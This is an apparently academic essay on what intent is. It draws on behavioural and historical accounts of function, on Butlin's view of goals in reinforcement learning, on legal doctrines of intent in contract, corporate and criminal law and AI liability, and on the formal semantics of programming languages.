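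Davis's essay contains two tests for this kind of intent. Under the prediction test, a system is pursuing a goal if we can predict its effects more easily by attributing the goal to it than by simulating its actions and internal state. The recovery test, which he takes from Alex Flint, is whether the system still reaches the goal after something disturbs it.

The woman sorting her shelf passes both. To predict each movement of her hands, we would need a very detailed model of her eyes, brain and muscles. But if we know she wants the books in alphabetical order, we can predict how the shelf will look in an hour, and that she'll fetch a stool if she can't reach the top shelf. She also re-sorts the shelf if someone scrambles it.

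By comparison, quicksort, a common sorting method, fails the recovery test. It picks one item, moves everything that belongs before it to one side and everything that belongs after it to the other, and then repeats this within each side. If the list is *Middlemarch*, *Emma*, *Ulysses*, *Dracula*, *Walden*, and the program picks *Middlemarch*, it puts *Emma* and *Dracula* on the left and *Ulysses* and *Walden* on the right. If someone then swaps *Dracula* with *Ulysses*, the program will still sort each side separately and finish with *Emma*, *Ulysses*, *Middlemarch*, *Dracula*, *Walden*. It doesn't correct the mistake because it never again compares titles from opposite sides.

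The prediction test is less clear. From "It will put the list in order" we can predict the program's output without tracing any comparisons, so quicksort passes on a literal reading of the test, although Davis says that sorting programs have no intent. He could reply that we can make the same prediction from the design stance, by knowing that this is a working sorting program. Attributing a goal to the program adds nothing, whereas attributing one to the woman also lets us predict the stool.

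Recovery is also fairly easy to program. With a few extra lines, a programmer could have the program check the finished list repeatedly and run quicksort again whenever two titles are out of order. The program would then keep returning the list to alphabetical order, but few people would say that those lines had given it an aim of its own. The tests are more convincing as signs of purpose, which can be very simple, than as a definition of intent.

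### Objections to the wider word

The worry that Davis's wider sense of "intent" would cover pale skin was answered by another commenter, who drew on Dennett's stances and argued that we should speak of algorithmic intent only where treating something as directed at a goal makes our description of its behaviour considerably shorter. Pale skin doesn't qualify, because it lets in more sunlight whatever the circumstances, and assuming a goal wouldn't help us predict any further behaviour.

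I think this answer works for one man's skin but less well for a population. The first commenter had asked what would follow if the atmosphere changed and the man's distant descendants evolved a different skin colour. The population would then have recovered from a disturbance over thousands of years. If we accept that timescale and count the whole line of descent as the system, the system does seem to steer towards a goal. We could say so without supposing that any of these people intends anything about vitamin D.

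Davis defends his wider use of "intent" partly by arguing that good concepts shorten our descriptions of the world. A commenter called gjm replied that brevity isn't the only thing we want from words, since a language with no redundancy would be hard to learn and small errors in it would have serious consequences. Also, when people discuss intent they are nearly always discussing human beings, so a usage that makes it easier to talk about fireflies and software, but harder to say whether a particular person meant to do something, may not be worth adopting.

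Davis's best reply is that the adjective "algorithmic" marks the difference. We call ice a form of water and also call water a liquid, and we avoid confusion by making clear which sense we mean. "Algorithmic intent" can work the same way as long as people keep the adjective, but they may well drop it. If someone accuses the father of intending to threaten his son, most listeners will take the charge to be about what he consciously set out to do. Davis is inclined to say that the father doesn't intend the threat in the sense in which a woman intends to sort her shelf. Davis also concedes that allowing talk of unconscious motives might lead to bitter accusations that nobody can easily disprove.

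### The giant lookup table

Any account based on behaviour has to deal with systems that behave in the right way for what seems to be the wrong reason. Philosophers often imagine a giant lookup table that stores a response to every possible input. Davis discusses one that imitates a conscious mind, but a table could also be used to sort books on a shelf. Each row lists one possible order of the books and the next book to move. A robot arm scans the shelf, finds the matching row and moves that book.

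The arm would sort the shelf, and would sort it again if someone scrambled the books, so it passes the recovery test. But it never compares two titles and contains nothing like a plan. Someone who thinks purpose is only a pattern in behaviour has to either say that the arm and the woman have the same purpose or look at something besides behaviour.

Davis doesn't dismiss internal mechanisms as irrelevant, but asks how such a table could come to exist. Seventy books can stand in about 10<sup>100</sup> different orders, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if there were room for the table, the right entries would not get there by luck, so something must have worked them out. Davis's principle is that behaviour this well suited to a goal has intent somewhere among its causes. Here, the intent would belong to whoever or whatever filled in the table.

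This seems a sensible thing to say about real tables, but it changes the account of purpose from one based on what a system does to one that asks where the system came from.

### Functions and history

Biologists have the same problem with organs. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise all day, so we can't tell which of the two it is for just by watching it. A natural answer, which *Function and Teleology* calls the etiological view, is that the heart is for pumping because pumping explains why it is there, and the noise doesn't.

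Larry Wright gave this idea its classic form in 1973. On his definition, the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, since animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts. Pumping is also a consequence of having a heart, so it meets both of the definition's conditions for a function. Thumping is a consequence of having a heart too, but hearts aren't there because they thump. The definition doesn't mention anyone's mind, though it also covers artefacts, and the explanation of why an artefact is there includes somebody's choice.

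In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a leak in a gas hose that poisons anyone who comes to repair the hose. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas is escaping because the leak is there. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but nobody thinks the function of the leak is to let out gas.

Ruth Millikan's 1984 version requires a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has a function if it descends by copying from earlier things and exists partly because of an effect they had. The hose's leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks that were copied because they poisoned people, so it has no function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, since it exists partly because earlier hearts pumped. Her version can therefore explain what a broken thing is for, which is hard to do with accounts based only on present behaviour.

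Geese provide another example of this advantage. A goose will fetch back an egg that rolls out of her nest, but she will also fetch a lightbulb. Going by behaviour alone, we might say that her goal is to gather every egg-shaped object nearby. A commenter in another online discussion doubted that geese prefer a nest with a lightbulb and a wooden block in it, and suggested that in the past, egg-shaped things near a nest were eggs. Millikan can say that the function of fetching is to recover eggs, because recovering eggs is why the behaviour persisted in earlier geese, and that fetching a lightbulb is a mistake.

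The philosopher Capraru argues that the historical account, in its usual form, ascribes too many functions in some cases and too few in others. He proposes adding a requirement that the effect contribute to a goal. He also considers functions that organisms have lost through evolution. The eyes of blind cave fish descend from eyes that selection kept because they could see, and we need a way to say that they are no longer for seeing. If Capraru is right to add the requirement, history alone doesn't determine what something is for, and we also need to know what counts as a goal.

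### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson described the hardest case for any historical account. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and goes home to write philosophy.

Swampman's heart pumps blood, but on Millikan's account it has no function, because it arose by luck and wasn't reproduced from earlier hearts. Davidson, who was concerned with thought, denied that the replica could recognize his friends or mean anything by its words, since it had never met the people or learned the words. But if Swampman picks up a kettle, fills it and looks for a cup, most of us will find it hard to deny that he intends to make tea.

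Defenders of the historical account usually accept the odd result. Millikan replies that her theory is about what functions are, not what we would say about imaginary creatures. This is reasonable up to a point, and it resembles Davis's dismissal of a lookup table that fills itself in by luck. We have no practice in classifying things that never happen, so our reactions to them may be weak evidence. But Swampman shows that the two accounts of purpose differ, since someone who goes by behaviour will say that he has goals from his first step, as will most functionalists.

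Some biologists and philosophers instead define a part's function by what it contributes now. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes a view on which a part has a function if its activity helps to maintain the organization that makes that activity possible. Swampman's heart would have a function from the start, because it keeps alive the body that keeps it beating. The view also separates organisms from hammers and thermostats, whose goals come from a user or designer. It handles Swampman's organs better than Millikan's account does, but it isn't obvious how it would apply to an action like making tea.

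### Functions and goals in machine learning

Millikan's account suggests that training could give a computer program a purpose, roughly as natural selection gives one to an organ. Butlin (2022) agrees in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, but thinks that only some kinds of training produce goals.

Butlin's first example is AlexNet, a system from 2012 that sorts pictures into a thousand categories. Its developers trained it by supervised learning. After it guessed the label for a picture, it was given the correct one, and an algorithm adjusted the strengths of its internal connections to make that label more likely next time. Combinations of connections that had the right effects persisted, much as useful organs do. Butlin concludes that parts of the trained system have functions, but he doesn't think AlexNet has a goal, any more than a heart does.

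He compares it with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen and the score. This is reinforcement learning. Nobody tells the system which move was correct. It receives only a reward, here a change in the score, and its move affects what it sees next. DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action a in situation s. After each move, it shifts the estimate in the direction of an error:

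R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing, but opening a door with it scores 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway towards its target. When the system first opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the reward is still 0, but the target is now 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. After enough games, the system reliably picks up the key, because doing so has led to the door.

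Butlin holds that a system has goals, and is an agent, only if it has learned to act in a way that is sensitive to means and ends. DQN meets this condition because it comes to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later, whereas AlexNet's guess about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A system that meets the condition keeps its goals if engineers later switch off the learning, because how it learned still explains what it does.

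Engineers could record everything DQN does and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy it. The copy would play just as well and would pass any behavioural test that DQN passes. Butlin concludes that the copy isn't an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to where its moves led. This verdict is awkward. The two systems have different histories, but one can doubt that the difference should matter so much. The copy picks up the key only because picking up the key led to the door for DQN. On Millikan's account, that arguably gives the copy's habit the function of getting to the door, so Butlin denies it only the further status of having a goal.

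He similarly holds that a language model such as GPT-3, which learns to predict the next word of existing texts, doesn't have goals, because its predictions during training don't affect what it reads next. He notes that developers also fine-tune some models with reinforcement learning. His argument gives no reason to deny goals to a model that has learned through rewards to take early steps for the sake of later ones.

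Language models may also inherit another kind of function from the words they use. Freire and colleagues report Grindrod's argument that a model's sentences have meaning in Millikan's sense because the model makes use of the functions its words have. They point out that even if Grindrod is right, it remains open whether the model means anything by those sentences.

### Intent or only purpose

Both accounts explain how a torpedo or a heart can have a purpose without experiencing anything, and the historical account also explains how a thing can fail at its purpose. It is less clear whether either account explains intent.

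One difficulty is that people do not intend everything their behaviour reliably brings about. Suppose that every evening Davidson flipped a switch, which lit the room and alerted a prowler, but he intended only one of these results. We could try to find out which by covering the window and seeing whether he still flipped the switch. The experiment would be useful because it would help us work out what he wants and believes.

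A man who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything about it is an even harder case. Attributing the goal to him doesn't make anything he has done easier to predict, and he has taken no action towards it that we could disturb. We can say that he would start building under the right conditions, but those conditions must include that he doesn't change his mind and that he believes he has the wood.

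Butlin doesn't claim to explain cases like this, and says that his account of goals isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Millikan does try to explain them. The squirrel-house intention may be the first of its kind, so it can't have been copied from earlier ones that led to squirrel houses, but she allows a thing to take its function from whatever produced it. Human beings have a capacity to form intentions, and evolution presumably kept it because people often carried out the intentions they formed. This particular intention then has the function of getting a squirrel house built, even if the man never starts building it. This is a serious attempt to explain intent by selection, but the thing that has the function is a state of one man's mind, so the account explains where individual psychology comes from while still referring to it.

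## The view that public rules decide what was intended

Suppose that the man who never gets round to building his squirrel house orders the wood for it from a timber merchant as a private joke, and the merchant delivers it. If the merchant sues for payment, the judge will first ask how a sensible merchant would have understood the order, rather than what the man had in mind. If it looked like any other order, the man has to pay, and lawyers will say that he intended to buy the wood.

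Some people see public rules only as a practical way to judge intent, since we can't look into people's minds. Others hold that, at least in law, a person's intention is simply whatever public rules assign to their words or actions. They can add that lawyers also attribute intentions to companies and parliaments, which have no single mind to hold them.

### A sale made as a joke

The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. Shortly before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy went into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and bet him that he wouldn't take $50,000 for his farm. The two men drank and argued, and Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check. Lucy wanted Mrs Zehmer to sign too, so Zehmer tore up the agreement and wrote a new one with "We" in place of "I". By Zehmer's account, she signed only after he told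 her that he was just needling Lucy. Lucy put the paper in his pocket and offered $5 to seal the bargain. Zehmer said that he then realized Lucy was serious and told him it was a joke. Lucy insisted that Zehmer had sold him the farm, and sued.

The court ordered the Zehmers to go through with the sale, mainly because the judges didn't believe Zehmer had been joking. The men had discussed the deal for about forty minutes, Zehmer had rewritten the document, and it allowed for a check of the title. This is ordinary reasoning from conduct to state of mind. But the judges added that the result would have been the same if Zehmer had been secretly joking, because the law treats a person as having the intention that fits "the reasonable meaning of his words and acts".

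Lawyers call this the objective theory of contract. Its main justification is that people need to be able to rely on what others say and sign. The day after the signing, Lucy arranged for his brother to put up half the money, and the day after that he hired an attorney. He could hardly have done either with confidence if a joke he never heard could undo the deal.

The court also stated an exception, which is that a party's private meaning counts if the other party knows about it. If Lucy had overheard what Zehmer told his wife, Lucy couldn't have held the Zehmers to the sale, even though Zehmer's state of mind would have been the same. So the theory ignores the promisor's secret thoughts but still depends on what the other party believes about them.

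Even an objective theory can depend on complicated beliefs. In *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case that the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) discusses in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who said he had bargained for old ones. One of the judges held that the trainer had to show that the farmer believed that the trainer believed that the farmer was promising old oats. Showing that the farmer believed the trainer wanted old oats was not enough.

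### Contracts that nobody reads

Contracts made by machines seem to depend less on what anyone was thinking. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a car park's ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and a driver accepts it by paying. In 2007 another English court applied similar reasoning to insurers whose software calculated quotes and issued policies automatically. The insurers had to honour each policy even though they didn't yet know it existed.

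Some legislatures have written this into statutes. Under a Connecticut law, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract between them even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, explain that the decision to use the system to make contracts supplies the intent the law requires.

On that explanation, these contracts still involve intent, but it is formed earlier and is more general. The insurer intends to honour whatever policies its software issues within certain limits, much as someone might sign a blank order form and hand it to an assistant. But nobody ever intended to insure this customer on these terms, so anyone who says that the insurer intended *this* policy is applying a rule rather than reporting what somebody had in mind.

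### Companies and legislatures

In 1909 the United States Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for illegal rebates that one of its managers had paid to sugar shippers. The manager knew what he was doing, and the court attributed his conduct to the company. In a case like this, the intent attributed to the company is that of a particular person.

Courts have sometimes gone further and combined what several people know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that if different employees each knew part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all those parts. The bank could therefore know something that no single employee did. Gervais and Nay call attributing mental states to companies an explicit legal fiction, which courts justify by the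 need to hold powerful organizations to account.

Legislatures raise the same problem, since judges often interpret a statute by asking what its makers intended. In an example that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous, a council bans "vehicles" from a park. Perhaps one councillor was thinking of cars, another was thinking of noisy motorcycles, and a third voted for the ban because her party leader told her to. A boy then rides into the park on a bicycle, and someone must decide whether the council intended to keep him out.

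In an 1899 essay, *The Theory of Legal Interpretation*, Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, said that judges should ask only what a normal speaker of English would mean by a statute's words in the circumstances in which they were used, not what the legislature meant. Max Radin attacked the idea of legislative intent more bluntly in *Statutory Interpretation* (1930). He thought there was almost no chance that several hundred legislators had exactly the same situations in mind, and that nobody could find out if they did.

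Richard Ekins answers them in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012). He agrees that we can't find the legislature's intent by adding up its members' private hopes. But legislators also intend to make law together by following a procedure. The bill sets out a plan that each of them can read, and each knows that the others are voting on the same plan. For Ekins, the legislature intends that plan, along with the reasons that make sense of it. The third councillor's loyalty to her leader, which explains her vote, is therefore not part of what the council decided.

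Ekins convincingly answers Radin's point that the members think different things, but his account still depends on their minds, because they must intend to take part in the procedure. Bratman distinguishes a plan, which people can share, from someone's having it. The text of the bill records a plan, but the council has that plan only if its members act and understand roughly what they are doing. Even so, the rules sometimes override what an individual meant, since a councillor who raises her hand at the wrong moment has usually still voted.

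### Three directors and a river

If a group has a view, we might expect to be able to work it out by counting what its members think. Suppose that three directors have to decide two things about their factory. P is the claim that its waste reaches the river, and Q is the claim that any waste reaching the river kills fish. They vote as follows:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
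| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent. B thinks the waste reaches the river but is harmless, and C thinks it would be harmful but never gets there. Yet a board that follows the majority on every question will hold that the waste reaches the river, that waste reaching the river kills fish, and that these two claims are not both true.

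This puzzle is called the discursive dilemma, and changing the voting rule doesn't get rid of it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) prove that, for claims connected like these, no method that meets three conditions will always give the group a complete and consistent set of views. The method must work whatever consistent views the members hold, give every member equal weight, and settle each claim in the same way from the members' votes on that claim alone.

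So the board has to give something up. It could vote on P and Q separately and accept whatever follows. It would then hold that its waste is killing fish, although two of its three directors deny this. Or it could vote only on whether both claims are true, and it would then hold that its waste is not killing fish. If a prosecutor asks what the company believed, the answer depends partly on which voting procedure the board used.

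The gap widens if we add a claim R, that the fish belong to a protected species, and suppose that A now rejects only P, B only Q and C only R. Each claim passes by two votes to one. If the board accepts what follows from all three, it holds that its waste is killing protected fish, even though no director agrees.

List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that a rational group's judgement on a claim can't in general be a function of its members' judgements on that same claim. But they also hold that a group's capacity to act like an agent must supervene on what its members contribute, meaning that the first can't differ unless the second does. The board's view about the fish therefore can't change unless the procedure changes or a director changes their vote on at least one of the claims.

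The dilemma therefore shows that a group can hold a view that no particular person holds, but not that it could hold one if nobody held any views. It also concerns judgements, and a board can judge that its waste kills fish without aiming to kill them. To intend something, the board would have to adopt an aim and guide its conduct by it, as Núñez requires of a person. Nothing in principle seems to stop a well-organized company from doing so. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organized groups are responsible for what they do, over and above their members, and that this supports holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law. If he is right, a company's intent may not be a fiction, but it would then be a fact about how the company works, which a court has to discover and can't create by its rules.

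### Levels of guilt

Criminal law provides the best evidence that lawyers do care about individual minds. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, distinguishes four levels of culpability. Suppose a man blows up a warehouse he owns and a squatter inside dies. If he did it to kill her, he acted purposely. If he only wanted to clear the site but was practically certain that the explosion would kill her, he acted knowingly. If he was aware of a substantial risk that someone was inside and went ahead without justification, he acted recklessly. If it never occurred to him that someone might be inside, but it would have occurred to any reasonable person, he acted negligently.

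Only a person who acts purposely has intent in the sense of an aim. Under the Code, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, while killing recklessly is usually manslaughter and killing negligently is a lesser offence. A film of the explosion might look the same in every case. The levels differ in what the owner wanted or was aware of, except for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Hal Ashton has drawn on distinctions like these to write definitions of intent for algorithms.

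Gervais and Nay interpret the Code differently. They say juries ask whether the evidence supports putting a defendant's conduct in a certain category, not whether he had a particular experience. They cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952), where the Supreme Court noted that intent normally has to be inferred from circumstances. A jury doesn't need to know how it felt to be the defendant, but the rest of *Morissette* counts against their view. Morissette, a junk dealer, collected spent bomb casings from an air force practice range and sold them at a profit of $84. He said he thought the air force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that taking them was enough to show intent. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors have to decide for themselves whether a defendant had a guilty intent, and a judge who tells them to presume it from the act removes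 intent as an element of the crime.

### Whose state of mind?

*Quoine v. B2C2* tested the two approaches on trades in which software made the decisions on both sides. On 19 April 2017, B2C2's trading software sold the cryptocurrency ether on Quoine's exchange at about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine had neglected to make some necessary changes to its systems, so the exchange had almost run out of orders, and its software was buying ether for certain customers at the best price available. Mr Boonen, B2C2's programmer, had set up its software to offer ether at about ten bitcoin if orders ever ran this low. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

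A buyer's mistake can undo a sale if the seller knew about it. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal doubted that the buyers had made the sort of mistake that could undo the sale, but also considered whether B2C2, the seller, had known of one. Nobody at B2C2 knew at the time that the trades were happening. Quoine suggested imagining that the parties had met on a trading floor just before the sale and asking what they would have known and agreed. The judges called this wholly artificial and held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades went through.

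Their reasoning depended on the software's being deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. To find out why it offered ether for ten bitcoin, they had to ask why Boonen had programmed it to. They considered whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept that price, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen hadn't thought about the customers for whom the exchange might be forced to buy. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an urgent email about a "database breakdown". The majority thought a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would not have done that, and B2C2 won.

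Lord Mance dissented, objecting that Boonen could never have had the relevant knowledge in advance unless he was a prophet or believed that every sale at that price would be a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He would have let Quoine cancel them, because B2C2 realized at once that something had gone badly wrong. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and didn't think that people who use them agree to be bound by obvious malfunctions.

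According to an article from SCL, the British Society for Computers and Law, the majority's approach may not be appropriate where a system has learned from data how to decide, rather than simply following instructions. The programmer may then have no view at all about the kind of decision that caused the trouble. Even the trial judge expected the law to develop further in cases where a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own".

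### Inferring a state of mind and replacing it

The courts in all these cases looked at outward signs, but in *Morissette* conduct is evidence of a state of mind, while under the objective theory of contract it replaces one. The difference would matter if a device could reliably reveal what someone was thinking on a given day. Morissette would have to go free if it showed that he honestly believed the casings were abandoned, but Lucy would still get the farm even if it showed that Zehmer was secretly joking.

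The Singapore Court of Appeal draws a similar distinction between actual and constructive knowledge. To decide whether a seller actually knew about a mistake, a judge may consider what a reasonable person in his place would have known, but only as evidence of what the seller himself knew. If the law requires only constructive knowledge, it's enough that a reasonable person would have known. The judges admit that the line can be hard to draw in practice, and they count deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

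Gervais and Nay mention that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes make it up, and they treat all three as showing how far law has moved away from individual psychology. Only imputing and inventing intent show something of the kind. They also say that contract law has never treated intent as an inner mental state. "Never" is too strong, because Mance describes a long-standing debate about whether contracts rest on outward agreement or on a real meeting of minds, although he thinks the first view has largely won.

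### Risky agents and useful attributions

Two recent theories try to apply this body of law to AI. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that present AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. People might then escape liability that depends on intent by having software act for them. Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also want the people who design, maintain and use such programs to owe reasonable care, whatever they had in mind.

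In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot that invents crimes and says someone committed them. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and would ask whether its makers took reasonable care in designing and training it. A person who publishes what a chatbot has written does have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would apply the ordinary rules of defamation to her, with some qualifications. For example, if she prompted the chatbot to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, they would treat that as meeting the test of knowledge or recklessness.

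They don't want outward standards for everyone, because considering a person's actual state of mind protects liberty. People who fear that a jury may misread their words tend to keep quiet. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online had some awareness of how threatening his messages were. The reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. This argument depends on a difference between a speaker's state of mind and a standard for his conduct. If intent were just whatever the rules assign, the Court would have had no reason to deliberate over which to use.

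For Gervais and Nay, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility in institutions. It separates binding promises from casual talk, marks degrees of blame, and triggers stricter duties. They argue that we should ask when treating AI systems' conduct as intentional would serve these purposes, rather than whether the systems "really" have intentions. They also report their experiments on how persistently AI agents pursue a task. They don't want to make the agents legal persons. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that use them, much as an employer answers for employees given broad discretion. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot's design to proceed against its maker.

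This is a sensible account of what courts use intent for, but it doesn't explain what intent is. A hospital may use patients' temperatures to decide whom to send home, but that use doesn't define temperature. Gervais and Nay themselves refuse to attribute criminal intent to an AI system, however useful that might be, because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed. They would look instead for people who recklessly released the system. They can fairly reply that the machine has intent in their functional sense but isn't fit to be punished. That still leaves open why intent makes people more blameworthy, and the natural answer is that it reflects what they were aiming at.

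### Whether assigned intent is a fiction

The obvious objection to the whole view is that the meaning of assigned intent depends on what intent means for an individual person. Ayres and Balkin quote an American summary of tort law under which someone who goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain is treated "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result". To understand this rule, a reader must already know what it is to desire a result.

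A defender might reply that many words, such as "checkmate," get their meaning from rules alone. We don't call checkmate a fiction just because there is no real king. Perhaps "intent" in contract law is the same kind of word. We could even delete it from *Lucy v. Zehmer* and say only that the Zehmers had to sell.

But we would still need to say when people have to sell, and here the comparison with chess fails. The rule is roughly that a seller must go through with the sale if a reasonable person would have thought he intended to. "Intended" here has to mean what Lucy thought about Zehmer, that he really meant to sell, because the rule would be circular if the word meant "intended according to the rule". Similarly, we can explain "looks like gold" only by mentioning gold, even though many things that look like gold are something else.

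Nonhuman legal persons also depend on individuals in practice. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years all of them, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders. When an idol sues, a person has decided to do so, and the law allows that person to be found, questioned and replaced. She thinks AI agents reverse this arrangement, since they can act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible.

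Assigned intent can still be useful. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems partly by their "intended purpose", which it defines as the use that the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An inspector can apply this definition by reading those documents, without interviewing the engineers, although the definition still refers to what the provider intends.

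Legal terms can also lose their original meaning. "Consideration", in contract law, now means what each side gives in exchange, which has little to do with considering anything. If machines keep trading with each other for long enough, judges may come to treat "intent" as a similar technical term and stop asking what a reasonable person would have believed about anybody's aims. The objection that this intent is a fiction would then be weak, but the public-rules view could no longer convincingly claim to explain what Zehmer was denying when he said that he never intended to sell his farm.

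## The claim that programming-language semantics codifies intent

The rule that made the Zehmers sell their farm still depended on what a reasonable person would have thought they intended. Programming languages also have public rules, but those rules determine what a program does from its text alone, whatever anyone had in mind. If people can write their aims into a program, a programming language may be able to codify intent in a way that contract law can't.

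### What a formal semantics is

A programming language needs a grammar, which determines which strings of symbols count as programs, and a semantics, which gives those programs meanings. The early designers struggled with both. White (2002), in *The Philosophy of Computer Languages*, quotes the leader of the project that created Fortran in the 1950s as saying "we simply made up the language as we went along". White explains that until a language had a semantics, people had no good way to tell whether a computer was running it correctly. If a program printed 6 on one computer and 7 on another, they had no standard for deciding which computer was wrong.

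One way to specify what programs in a language mean is to write a manual in ordinary prose. Turner, in *Programming Languages as Mathematical Theories*, notes that Java's is almost 600 pages long. He also quotes a complaint from 2000 that Java's rules prohibited standard ways of making programs faster and omitted guarantees that many existing programs needed to run safely. A formal semantics replaces the prose with mathematics.

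There are three main kinds of formal semantics, and we can apply all of them to one short program. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both exactly. The numbers that divide both 48 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so the answer for this pair is 6. If x and y start out as 48 and 18, this program will print it:

```
while x mod y ≠ 0 do
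    r := x mod y;
    x := y;
    y := r
write y
```

Here "x mod y" is the remainder when we divide x by y, and "x := y" means "put the value of y into x". The loop does all the computation, and the last line only prints the answer.

### Operational semantics

An operational semantics describes how each instruction changes the memory of an imaginary machine. The contents of the memory at one moment are called a state. In our example, a state consists of the values of x, y and r. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, gives rules for a small language, and in words they come to this:

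- To run "x := E", work out the value of E in the current state and put it in x. Nothing else changes.
- To run "P; Q", run P, then run Q in the state that P leaves behind.
- To run "while B do P", check whether B is true. If it is false, stop and leave the state as it is. If it is true, run P, then run the whole loop again from the new state.

On the first pass through our loop, the machine puts 12 in r, because 48 divided by 18 leaves a remainder of 12. It then puts 18 in x and 12 in y. The full run looks like this:

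| | x | y | x mod y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48 | 18 | 12 |
| After the first pass | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| After the second pass | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The remainder is now 0, so the loop stops and the program prints 6.

It matters that the machine is imaginary. Turner argues that a physical computer can't determine what a program means, because then whatever it did would be correct. If a faulty computer multiplied 13 by 74 and got 16, we would have to accept that the program meant 16. We call this a malfunction because we have a standard for multiplication that doesn't depend on the computer.

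### Denotational semantics

A denotational semantics gives each program a mathematical object as its meaning. Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, introduce the idea by distinguishing numerals from numbers. The numerals "6", "VI" and, in binary notation, "110" are different expressions for the same number. In their rules for binary, the numeral 0 stands for zero and 1 stands for one. Writing a 0 at the end of a numeral doubles the number it stands for, and writing a 1 at the end doubles the number and adds one. So 11 stands for three and 110 for six. With these rules, we can prove that the usual method of adding numerals digit by digit gives the right number. Scott and Strachey remark that before we had the rules, it didn't make sense to ask whether the method was right.

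They treat commands in the same way, except that a command stands for a function that takes one state to another. The function for two commands in sequence is the first command's function followed by the second's. If we ignore r, one pass through our loop takes (x, y) to (y, x mod y), so it takes (48, 18) to (18, 12).

The loop as a whole is harder, because it may run any number of times. Its function f has to satisfy two equations:

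f(x, y) = (x, y) if x mod y = 0

f(x, y) = f(y, x mod y) otherwise

We can define f without circularity, even though it appears on both sides of the second equation, by building it in stages. We begin with a function that has no values. The first stage adds values for the pairs where the loop stops immediately, such as (12, 6). The second adds pairs that need one pass, such as (18, 12). The third adds pairs that need two passes, such as (48, 18), which gets the value (12, 6). Putting all the stages together gives f. If a loop never stops from some starting point, no stage gives that point a value.

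If we look only at its inputs and what it prints, the program stands for the function that takes any two positive whole numbers to their greatest common divisor. So does a program that keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes (48, 18) to (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and then (6, 6). White calls two programs observationally equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. These two are equivalent for positive whole numbers, but after running on (48, 18), the first leaves 12 in x and the second leaves 6, so we couldn't swap them freely inside a larger program that later used x.

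### Axiomatic semantics

An axiomatic semantics consists of rules for proving what will be true after a program runs, given what was true before. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces this approach to papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969).

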